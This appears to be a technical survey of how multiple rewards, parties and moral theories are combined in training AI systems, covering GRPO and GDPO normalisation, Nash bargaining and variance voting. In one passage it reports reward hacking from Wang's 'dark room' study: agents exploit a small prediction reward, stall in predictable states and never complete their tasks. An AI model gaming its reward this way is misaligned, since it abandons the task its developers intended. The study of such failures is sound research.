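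The main theorem in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* concerns how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall in welfare is at most

C × √((r² + d × r² × log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

with probability 1 − δ. Here M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, d is the number of features that describe a response, and r is the much smaller number of combinations of features that matter to the parties. C measures how poorly the data covers the best policy. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the bound. More parties also help at first, because they all provide information about which combinations matter.

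The same bound holds for the mean, the Nash product and the minimum. As far as this bound is concerned, a developer can choose between the rules on moral grounds without needing more data for one than for another. But the proof covers only statistical error, and it measures each rule's shortfall by that rule's own definition of welfare. It doesn't show that the three policies are similar or equally good for the parties.

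The tests are simulations with no language model. One has 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences, three prompts and nine possible responses to each. Half of the parties supply twice as many comparisons as the rest. A policy chosen for Nash welfare came closer to the best achievable Nash welfare than policies based on one pooled reward model, even when the pooled model gave every party equal weight. More data did not remove the pooled policies' disadvantage. The Nash policy also achieved higher average welfare, and higher welfare for the worst-off party, than the pooled policy that counted every comparison equally. These results support keeping the parties' rewards separate. They are weaker evidence for choosing the Nash product, because the comparison did not include policies trained for the mean or the minimum.

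### Nash bargaining between sentences

Some language-model methods are named after Nash but do not use Nash welfare. Nash learning from human feedback, which *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* and Halpern and colleagues both discuss, treats training as a game between two policies. The goal is an equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. The method needs no reward scores, so it avoids the problems of units and zero points, but it has no disagreement point, and the two policies are not parties seeking a fair division.

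*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bargaining objective in language-model training, with the sentences of a single response as the parties. A reward model normally gives a whole response one score, without showing which sentences contributed to it. The method divides that score among the sentences, then each sentence's share among its tokens.

To estimate a sentence's influence, the program replaces it with several variants and records how much the reward changes. It combines these changes with the model's numerical representations of the sentences to produce an influence vector vᵢ for each one. The vectors contribute to a shared direction *h* with positive weights βᵢ, and a sentence's utility is how well its own vector aligns with *h*:

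h = Σ βⱼvⱼ, uᵢ = vᵢ·h

The objective is the sum of log uᵢ, the logarithm of a Nash product with a disagreement point of zero. In practice, the program searches for weights at which uᵢ × βᵢ = 1 for every sentence, then gives each sentence a share of the reward proportional to its utility.

Suppose a response has two sentences whose influence vectors are at right angles and have lengths 2 and 1. With equal weights, their utilities would be 4 and 1, so the first sentence would receive 80% of the reward. The balance condition gives weights of 0.5 and 1 and utilities of 2 and 1, so the first sentence receives 67%. Bargaining divides the reward more evenly but still gives the more influential sentence a larger share.

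Doubling the length of one vector would change these shares, even though the choice that maximizes the Nash product does not depend on units. That seems acceptable here because all the influence estimates come from the same reward model, so a longer vector reflects a larger effect on the same score.

Chen and colleagues report more stable training and competitive performance on preferences. They say they chose Nash bargaining for its mathematical properties, not for its meaning in game theory, and that other methods with similar properties could replace it. The shares always sum to the original reward, so the bargaining affects how credit is divided among a response's sentences but not the response's total score.

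## Reward scale and normalization in reinforcement learning with several rewards

A developer who combines rewards in a weighted sum doesn't fully control how much each one counts, because many training algorithms rescale the total before using it. DeepSeek introduced one such algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in 2024, and it is commonly used to teach language models to reason and use tools.

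PPO needs a second network that predicts how much reward the policy will get. GRPO does without one by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. If response *j* has a total reward of Rⱼ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them, with or without weights, and compute the advantage from the sum.

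Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to a reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor that multiplies all the rewards. But doubling only one reward still increases its share of the total.

### Stated weights and effective weights

Let wᵢ be the stated weight of reward *i*, sᵢ its standard deviation in the group, and zᵢ the number of standard deviations by which a response's score lies above the group's mean. The advantage is then

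A = (w₁s₁z₁ + … + wₖsₖzₖ) / S

where S is the standard deviation of the total. The formula for the variance of a sum gives

S² = Σ wᵢ²sᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼsᵢsⱼρᵢⱼ

with the second sum running over all pairs of rewards, and ρᵢⱼ standing for the correlation between two of them. Every zᵢ has the same spread, so the effective weight of a reward is wᵢsᵢ, its stated weight times its standard deviation.

Suppose a model learns to call software tools with two equally weighted rewards: a format reward of 0 or 1, and a reward between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the call. If half the responses have the right format, the format reward has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 2, its effective weight is four times as large. Once 99% of responses have the right format, the format reward's standard deviation falls to about 0.1 and the ratio becomes 20 to 1.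 The effective weights therefore change during training and from prompt to prompt, even though the stated weights stay equal.

The divisor S is the same for every response in a group, so it determines how strongly the prompt influences training, not how the responses rank. If a response is one standard deviation above the mean on each of two rewards with equal effective weight, its advantage is 1 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, 1.41 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when their correlation is −0.5.

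A reward with a wide range can also dominate S. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses and three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while the third is nearly uncorrelated with them but has about nine times their standard deviation. Its variance alone makes up 91.1% of S², so the correlation between the first two barely affects the advantages.

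### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose reversing the order of the two steps. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, first normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A′ = w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

This is the variance-normalised sum that picked response A in the earlier example, recomputed for each prompt. The standard deviations no longer appear, so the effective weights equal the stated ones. A final step subtracts the mean of A′ over all prompts in the training batch and divides by its standard deviation. This stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and training occasionally failed without it.

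Liu and colleagues explain the method with the smallest case, two responses and two yes/no rewards. The table shows the advantage of the response with the higher total, before GDPO's final step. The middle column is for a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Outcome | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on one reward, ties on the other | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
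| Wins on both rewards | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| Each response wins on one reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two responses per prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns any difference in their total rewards into ±0.71. A response that scores higher on both rewards therefore gets the same signal as one that scores higher on only one. In a batch of many prompts, a prompt on which one response is better in every respect should probably influence the policy more than a prompt on which it is better in one respect, and GDPO preserves that difference.

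GDPO also changes the relative advantages of responses to the same prompt. Suppose two of four responses pass only the first test, a third passes only the second, and the last fails both. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives 0.37 to the first two and 0.63 to the third, because fewer responses passed the second test.

Liu and colleagues count both effects as recovered information, but the second is harder to defend. If the developer gave the tests equal weight, the three responses are equally good by the developer's standard, and GRPO treats them that way. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that GRPO in general can't distinguish responses with the same total. They regard this as a defect, but it is one only if adding up the rewards was the wrong rule.

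GDPO doesn't always separate such ties either. When two responses pass only the first test and a third passes only the second, the two rewards are exact opposites within the group. With equal weights, their normalised scores cancel and all three advantages are zero. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who say GDPO would separate the responses in this case.

### Results on tools, maths and code

For the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with the format and correctness rewards described above, sampling four responses to each question. The table gives averages over five training runs.

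| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached about the same correctness reward in training as GDPO but never learned the required format, probably because the correctness reward has a wider range than the format reward. When four responses make equally good tool calls and differ only in format, GRPO's division scales that difference up to the size a difference in correctness would have, while the variant leaves it small.

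On maths, the reward for a correct answer conflicted with the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to learn. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the policy earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, faster under GDPO. With the smallest model, it began to fall again under GRPO after about 400 of the 500 steps, and the longest responses grew sharply. Under GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

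The table shows results on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each cell gives accuracy first, then the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

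Every model lost some accuracy as its answers got shorter, but it lost less under GDPO. The set has only 30 problems, so a gap of two or three points is less than one problem, even with 16 answers sampled for each. Across all five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO had higher accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons and GRPO in four. GDPO had fewer over-long responses in all 15.

That pattern fits the formula. If one of 16 responses is over the limit, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, so GDPO puts that response 4 points behind the others on length. If half of the 16 are correct, GDPO puts the wrong responses only 1.9 points behind the correct ones on correctness. GDPO therefore penalises a rare length violation about twice as heavily as a wrong answer, whereas GRPO with equal weights penalises the two equally.

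On programming problems, the larger DeepSeek model received rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers. GDPO raised the pass rate by 1 to 3 points on all four benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were almost the same under both methods, but GDPO led to fewer over-long answers and fewer bugs on every benchmark. Ye and colleagues, at Apple, also found that separate normalisation improved on GRPO when they trained image-captioning models with rewards for accuracy, completeness and clear language.

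Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness in the larger DeepSeek model by lowering the weight on the length reward, but reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long answers on AIME. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, this change raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is above the level before training, with 12.3% of responses over the limit. Under GRPO, it gave 53.3% accuracy with 29.2% over the limit. Adjusting the weight then also had a more predictable effect on length.

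### When a coefficient cancels

A weight can fail much more completely than this. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps and received 10 points for completing its task and nothing for failing. Success was rare early in training, so Wang added a small reward for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step this reward was

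c × (prediction accuracy now − prediction accuracy at the previous step)

with c = 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the steps add up to *c* times the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, which can't exceed 0.1. Compared with 10 points for success, that looks harmless.

But with this reward, agents of all three sizes tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, ended up predicting perfectly but never succeeding. They used all 50 steps and stayed in situations they could fully predict. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle in cognitive science about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

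The explanation lies in groups where every attempt fails. The task reward is then the same for all of them, so only the prediction reward varies. If gⱼ is the total gain in accuracy in attempt *j*, the advantage is

Aⱼ = c(gⱼ − mean of g) / (c × standard deviation of g + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The coefficient *c* appears above and below the line and cancels. Suppose four failed attempts have gains of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, whether *c* is 0.1 or 0.01. If the fourth attempt had succeeded instead, the 10 points would have raised the standard deviation to about 5, and the gap between the first and third attempts would have been nearly 200 times smaller.

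Wang tested this by training with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Success ended at 1% or less in all three runs, and the largest advantages in failed groups were between about 7 and 9, with no trend. Normalising four totals can produce an advantage of at most 1.5, but Wang's software pools every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values, before normalising. Limiting the total prediction reward gave no protection because the software never normalised that total.

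The cancellation requires that all the attempts in a group earn the same task reward and that the prediction reward vary more than anything else in the total. Wang's agents also lost 0.1 points for invalid actions, so with a small enough *c*, differences in that penalty would dominate the group and GRPO would amplify those instead. Wang also found that the prediction reward could dominate when task rewards weren't exactly equal, as in a simulated web shop where the graded task scores varied little.

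Further runs with the 4-billion-parameter model separate the causes.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| The same, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| The same, normalising each reward separately | 31.2% |
| GRPO with random noise in place of the prediction reward | 23.4% |
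| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6% |

Removing the division alone prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. Separate normalisation, in the style of GDPO but with a limit on the prediction reward's contribution, also prevented the collapse, but the agent still performed well below the baseline. Like the division, this method amplifies small differences, though less strongly. The run with random noise suggests that amplifying irrelevant differences is enough to slow learning, but that complete collapse also requires a reward the agent can exploit.

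Most of these figures come from a single run at a quarter of the usual training budget, so differences of a few points mean little. The collapse is much better supported, because it occurred in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the ordinary division throughout, including runs with larger groups.

The same algebra may partly explain why lowering the weight on length had so little effect under GRPO. When all 16 answers to a hard maths problem are wrong, they differ only in length, so a length weight of 0.25 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising, and lowering the length weight had little effect there too.

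### Disagreement over the remedy

Hu and colleagues agree that scale is a problem in GRPO's divisor but not that it is one in the sum. Their method leaves the top of the formula unchanged and replaces S with the square root of the sum of all the correlations, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1:

A = (w₁s₁z₁ + … + wₖsₖzₖ) / √(Σ ρᵢⱼ)

In Hu and colleagues' example with three rewards, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, and the correlated pair now affects the divisor more than the third reward does. Within the group, though, the third reward keeps its much larger effective weight. They want this because they treat a reward's scale as part of the developer's choice of weights.

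Their formula also avoids the cancellation that Wang found. If only one reward varies in a group, the correlations sum to 1 and its coefficient does not cancel. Conflicting rewards are a greater risk. If every gain on one reward brings a proportional loss on another, the correlations sum to 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The numerator is usually not zero, so the program divides it by a number close to zero and the advantages become very large.

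The experiments used seven rewards for writing code, with weights from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 24.1% of 228 test problems after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 16.2% for GDPO and 15.8% for GRPO. Its average over four benchmarks was 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at the three smaller model sizes, though the smallest model solved nine of the 228 problems with CorrGRPO, eight with GDPO and seven with GRPO. On tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by about 3 points with each of two models.

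Liu and colleagues apply GDPO's weights after normalising the rewards. If a developer builds the weights into the rewards beforehand, normalisation removes the weights, and correct formatting counts as much as passing every test.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) rejects normalising each reward separately. A robot's reward often has ten or more terms, some for the task and others for goals such as saving energy. Engineers tune the relative sizes of these terms, and separate normalisation would undo that work. Munn and colleagues therefore subtract each term's own mean but divide all the terms by the standard deviation of the total over the whole batch. A small term can then receive full-size advantages only if it dominates the entire batch, not just one group.

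Across 13 simulated tasks, their method improved on PPO by an average of 4.6%, with larger gains where the reward terms conflicted more. But the method also adjusts the training updates to keep secondary terms from working against the task, so the reported gain provides little evidence about the effect of normalisation alone.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate normalisation but replaces fixed weights. A policy learns some rewards sooner than others, and once nearly every response does well on one, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. GDPO scales that noise up until it counts as much as a reward the policy is still learning. *SAW* instead multiplies each reward's weight by the reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch. A reward with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient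 of about 0.05, while one with a mean and standard deviation of 0.1 has a coefficient of 1. If the two start with equal weights, the second receives about 95% of the total weight.

Adding the weights from He and colleagues improved results only slightly. In tool calling with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 36.4% with GRPO and from 35.6% to 36.6% with GDPO. Without the weights, GDPO did slightly worse than GRPO, whereas Liu and colleagues had found the opposite using the same model size and training data but an earlier version of the benchmark. On summaries scored out of 20 for quality and conciseness, the weights raised scores by 0.6 points with GRPO and 0.3 with GDPO.

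The coefficient of variation also reintroduces the zero-point problem, because adding a positive constant to a reward raises its mean but not its standard deviation, which lowers its weight. He et al. acknowledge this and measure each reward from its lowest possible value, but a learned reward model has no such value.

The following table compares how much a reward counts under each method relative to the others, where CVᵢ is the coefficient of variation.

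| Method | Relative weight of reward *i* | What the program divides the total by |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | wᵢsᵢ | Its standard deviation in the group |
| CorrGRPO | wᵢsᵢ | A sum of correlations in the group |
| Munn and colleagues | wᵢsᵢ | Its standard deviation in the batch |
| GDPO | wᵢ | Its standard deviation in the batch |
| GDPO with stage-aware weights | wᵢ × CVᵢ | Its standard deviation in the batch |

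### Whether to divide at all

A simpler response is to stop dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Wang's results favour this, but the tool-calling results of Liu and colleagues do not. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that the choice depends on how noisy the reward is. Suppose a reward model's scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 2, dividing shrinks the noise to about 0.24. If the responses are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing inflates the noise to 0.98, and nearly all of the training signal on that prompt is noise.

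Li and colleagues tested this by training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on general prompts with a learned reward model. Dropping the division raised the model's length-corrected win rate on one benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%. When they multiplied the reward by a measure of how much a response differed from the others, dropping the division still helped on the first benchmark but made no clear difference on creative writing. It also had little effect on maths, where the reward was an exact 0 or 1. These experiments are about noise in the combined reward, so they don't directly show how to balance several rewards.

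In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing by the reward's standard deviation when there is one exact yes/no reward. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 50% and 0.1 at p = 1%. They prove, for a simplified policy, that the expected reward changes more smoothly where the standard deviation is small, so training can safely take larger steps there. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger in those places. In their maths experiments, this helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion.

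These findings are compatible. Small differences between exact rewards for the main task are informative, and scaling them up can speed up learning. When the differences come from noise or from a minor reward that the policy can exploit, scaling them up is harmful. With several rewards, one group can contain both kinds of difference, and the standard deviations don't show which is which.

### What equal scales assume

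Giving every reward the same spread assumes that a reward's spread over the sampled responses is unrelated to its importance. This is often reasonable for learned reward models, because their units reflect how consistently raters chose. Without normalisation, a trivial quality that raters agreed on could have a large effective weight that no one intended.

However, the spread of a reward can also show how much the choice between answers matters on a particular prompt. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.97 for safety, while another scores 0.1 and 0.99. A plain sum puts the first answer well ahead, at 1.87 to 1.09. If GDPO compares only these two answers, they tie, because each is better on one reward and normalizing the rewards separately removes the size of each gap. If the safety scale has a definite meaning and both scores count as safe, the more helpful answer should rank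 higher.

The choice is harder for a safety test that 99% of responses pass. GDPO penalises the rare failure heavily, whereas the method of He and colleagues would give the safety test only about 9% of the weight it gives a correctness test that half of the responses pass. The lower weight is better if the failures are grading errors, but dangerous if they are instructions for making a weapon, so someone has to look at the failures.

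A developer can divide each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured once over a large and varied set of prompts. This removes the reward's arbitrary unit but preserves differences in how much is at stake on each prompt. Yu and colleagues did something similar with their penalty for unfamiliar responses. The standard deviation depends on the chosen prompts, but it doesn't change with every group, so safety still has little influence on prompts where all responses are equally safe.

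The same choice determines the effect of weighting rival readings of an ambiguous goal by their probability. Suppose one reading of a request has a 1% chance of being right, and the other readings score all the sampled responses equally. It makes sense to use the improbable reading to choose the best response, since the others don't distinguish between them. But GRPO would also cancel the 1% weight, so the policy would change as much as if that reading were certain.

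## Voting among moral theories inside one agent

A developer who weights rival readings of a goal by their probability follows the central idea of the moral parliament. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) turns that idea into two training methods. Each moral theory has its own reward function and a credence, the degree of belief that the theory is correct. In one method, the theories control the agent through voting, and each has a limited supply of votes. The other method normalises each theory's values and adds them up.

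### Four trolley problems

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit several people, and the only way to save them is to harm someone else. Ecoffet and Lehman built four versions as gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time. Their version of utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed. Their version of deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing a man onto the track as worse than redirecting the trolley.

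| Dilemma | Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing, and the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Classic | Switch the trolley to a track with 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Double | Do nothing, and the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Switch the trolley to a track with 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
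| Doomsday | The two classic options | as above | as above |
| Doomsday | Trigger an event that harms a great many people | −300 | −10 |

In the fourth dilemma, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie is morally neutral under utilitarianism and wrong under deontology, though much less wrong than the push.

Ecoffet and Lehman mapped the agent's choices for 300 values of X, from 1 to 10, and 300 divisions of credence, using one training run per method. When training didn't settle, they usually showed the map they judged most representative. The results are good evidence of how the rules behave in simple cases, but weak evidence of how reliably they would train in harder ones.

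The obvious rule is to multiply each theory's values by its credence and add them. Suppose X is 5 and the agent's credence in utilitarianism is 60%. In the classic dilemma, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −3, so the agent switches. Multiplying deontology's values by 10 lowers switching to −4.6 and leaves doing nothing at −3, so the agent does nothing. Both sets of numbers represent the same deontological preferences, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that any fact determines which set is right.

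### Proportional say

Their alternative, a principle called proportional say, makes a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on the scale of its values. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and votes use up that budget at the same rate for all theories. The program then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

Credence multiplies the votes rather than the budget, which prevents a theory from gaining influence when it is split into variants. Suppose instead that credence set the budget, with 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, and that a vote costs the square of its size. Utilitarianism can buy a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, and deontology one of 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If someone then divides deontology into two variants with credences of 20% each, each variant can buy a vote of 0.45. Together they have 0.89 and win, although both variants want exactly what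 deontology wanted before. Multiplying votes by credence avoids this, because 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The bargaining formula of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also avoids it, because it raises each theory's gain to the power of its credence and multiplies the results, and two equal gains raised to the power 0.2 multiply to that gain raised to the power 0.4.

### Nash voting

In the first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network that votes on its behalf. At every step the network can vote for or against each action, by any amount. The agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total, and the program deducts from each theory's budget based on the votes it cast. In the main experiments the deduction was the absolute size of the vote, because using the square made training less stable.

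The networks train against each other, each to maximise its own theory's total value. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no theory could do better by changing only its own votes. The method is named after this equilibrium and does not use the Nash product.

In the classic trolley dilemma, the theory with more credence always determined the outcome, however many people were on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman call this stakes insensitivity. It happens because each episode contains only one decision that matters and unused votes are worthless afterwards, so both theories use all their votes even when one has little at stake.

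Nash voting also never chose to switch in the double dilemma, apart from minor artefacts, although switching looks like a good compromise. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 60% and each theory has a budget of 1. After weighting, utilitarianism can cast 0.6 votes for pushing, and deontology has 0.4 votes in total. Pushing stays ahead by 0.2 whether deontology votes against it, for another option or some of both, so the majority theory has no reason to accept a compromise.

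Two changes helped. One gave the agent a single budget for two classic dilemmas, with the number of people at risk in the second not revealed in advance. When few people were at risk in the first, saving votes for the second became worthwhile, and the results showed some sensitivity to stakes. The other change was to train the networks for the double dilemma without identifying the theory they would face. The possible opponents included an artificial "altered deontology", which gave pushing −1 and switching −4. When utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the agent occasionally switched. This suggests that compromise had been lacking partly because each network could predict the other's votes.

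Repeating decisions did not always solve the problem, though. When the agent faced two double dilemmas in a row, training never settled, and Ecoffet and Lehman could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. They also suggest, without testing it, that a theory could gain by creating situations where its rivals have a lot at stake and so use up their votes.

### The parliament's pretended lottery

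In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) had anticipated the problem of an all-powerful majority. He wanted a theory with little credence to prevail on the issues most important under that theory, in exchange for giving way on others. In his example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism lives mostly for themselves but donates part of their income to research on existential risks.

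Under an ordinary majority vote, the egoist delegates would have no reason to make that concession. Bostrom therefore asks us to imagine that the delegates expect a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the vote, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord adopt the same device. They note that real legislators would eventually discover the deception, but a philosopher can stipulate that imaginary ones don't.

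In the double dilemma, the lottery gives both sides a reason to compromise. With X = 5 and 60% credence in utilitarianism, delegates who make no deal expect a 60% chance of pushing and a 40% chance of doing nothing, which is worth −2.6 to utilitarianism and −2.4 to deontology. Switching is worth −2 to utilitarianism and −1 to deontology, so both sides gain by agreeing to vote for it. The same is true for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%.

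Ecoffet and Lehman discuss real lotteries but not this pretended one. They object that a real lottery gives even a theory with 0.1% credence some chance of choosing an action that every other theory considers disastrous. If the agent held such a lottery at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of that action being chosen at least once would be 63%. A pretended lottery avoids this risk. Their method also doesn't let theories make binding deals, so its failure to compromise is evidence against tactical voting without negotiation, but much weaker evidence against a parliament.

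Negotiation is harder to program than voting, however. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates count too, 10% that all animals count and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. Pork pie is the best choice under the theory she finds most likely, and linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They base this on their judgement of what the delegates would plausibly do, and they acknowledge that fully specifying the parliament may be as hard as the problem of ideal government.

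### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method prevents tactical voting by fixing each theory's votes to its actual preferences. The score of action *a* in state *s* is

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, and Qᵢ is the expected total value, according to theory *i*, of taking the action and then following the combined policy. μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. To get σᵢ, the program computes the variance of Qᵢ over the actions in each state, averages it over the states the agent meets and takes the square root. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

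They derive this formula from Nash voting. Suppose a theory's votes must match its values except for their zero point and scale, which it may choose, and each vote uses up its square from a fixed budget. Moving the zero point affects every action equally and cannot change the winner, so the theory chooses the zero point that uses the least budget, which is the mean. It then enlarges its votes until they use up the budget, which amounts to dividing by the standard deviation. The proof assumes that the agent's votes don't affect which states it visits. It also depends on counting squared votes against the budget. The Nash voting experiments count absolute values, which would lead instead to subtracting the median and dividing by the average distance from it.

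Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord had reached the same normalisation through two other arguments in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. With ordinary geometric distance, equal influence means equal variance. Their second argument requires that a tiny increase in credence benefit every theory equally, by that theory's own standard, which also leads to equal variance.

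They reject the simpler method of giving every theory the same range, and one of their cases shows why. Sophie has 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. With equal ranges, a single lie counts as much as that outcome, so she must not lie to a murderer to save her family. Utilitarianism has almost no influence over her ordinary decisions because its range is stretched to cover a few extreme outcomes she will never face.

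In the gridworlds, variance voting was sensitive to stakes even with a single decision. A simplified calculation shows how by treating the classic dilemma as one choice between two outcomes, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10. The utilitarian σ is then about 2.6 and the deontological σ is 0.5. With a utilitarian credence of 60%, the agent switches when X is above about 4.5. The threshold rises to 6.2 at 50% and 8.8 at 40%.

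Variance voting also found the compromise in the double dilemma when the credences were fairly close. At X = 5, the two theories' values have the same standard deviation. Applied to that state alone, the formula selects switching when the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%, the same range that the pretended lottery gives.

The guard dilemma tests whether the theories' values account for shared control. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions, assumes that each theory controls the next step. Utilitarianism then votes for lying because its estimate assumes that pushing will follow, but it loses the vote on pushing. With values learned this way, the agent often lied to the guard and then did nothing, which is worse than necessary for deontology and no help to utilitarianism. When Ecoffet and Lehman instead estimated values from the actions that the combined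 policy would take, this pointless lie almost disappeared.

### An option that neither theory wants

The doomsday dilemma exposed a serious weakness in variance voting. Adding a doomsday option changed many of the agent's decisions from switching to doing nothing, even though neither theory would ever recommend doomsday.

The following calculation shows the effect in one state, with X = 5 and a utilitarian credence of 60%. It simplifies the actual method, which averages the variance over many states.

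| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontological value | −1 | 0 | −10 |
| **Without doomsday** | | | |
| Utilitarian, normalised | 1.00 | −1.00 | |
| Deontological, normalised | −1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Weighted total | 0.20 | −0.20 | |
| **With doomsday** | | | |
| Utilitarian, normalised | 0.72 | 0.69 | −1.41 |
| Deontological, normalised | 0.59 | 0.82 | −1.41 |
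| Weighted total | 0.67 | 0.74 | −1.41 |

Adding Doomsday raises the utilitarian standard deviation from 2 to 140 and the deontological one from 0.5 to 4.5. The utilitarian preference for switching falls from 2 normalised points to 0.03, while the deontological preference for doing nothing falls only to 0.22. The agent would now need a credence of about 89% in utilitarianism for that theory to prevail, up from just over 50%.

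Averaging over states doesn't remove the problem. Suppose doomsday is available in only one state in 100, and the others are classic dilemmas with X between 1 and 10. The average utilitarian σ still rises from 2.6 to about 14, and the deontological σ from 0.5 to 0.67. With a utilitarian credence of 60%, the agent would switch only if X were above 15, which never happens in these dilemmas.

Dividing by another measure of spread, whether the range, the average distance from the median or the average difference between two options, also makes "do nothing" win in the one-state example.

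Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy, described earlier, would leave doomsday out of the calculation because both theories rank it below the other options. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory could bring it back. Suppose the agent gives 1% credence to a theory that ranks doomsday first. Doomsday would then count towards the spread again, and the agent would do nothing instead of switching, even if the new theory ranks those two options equally.

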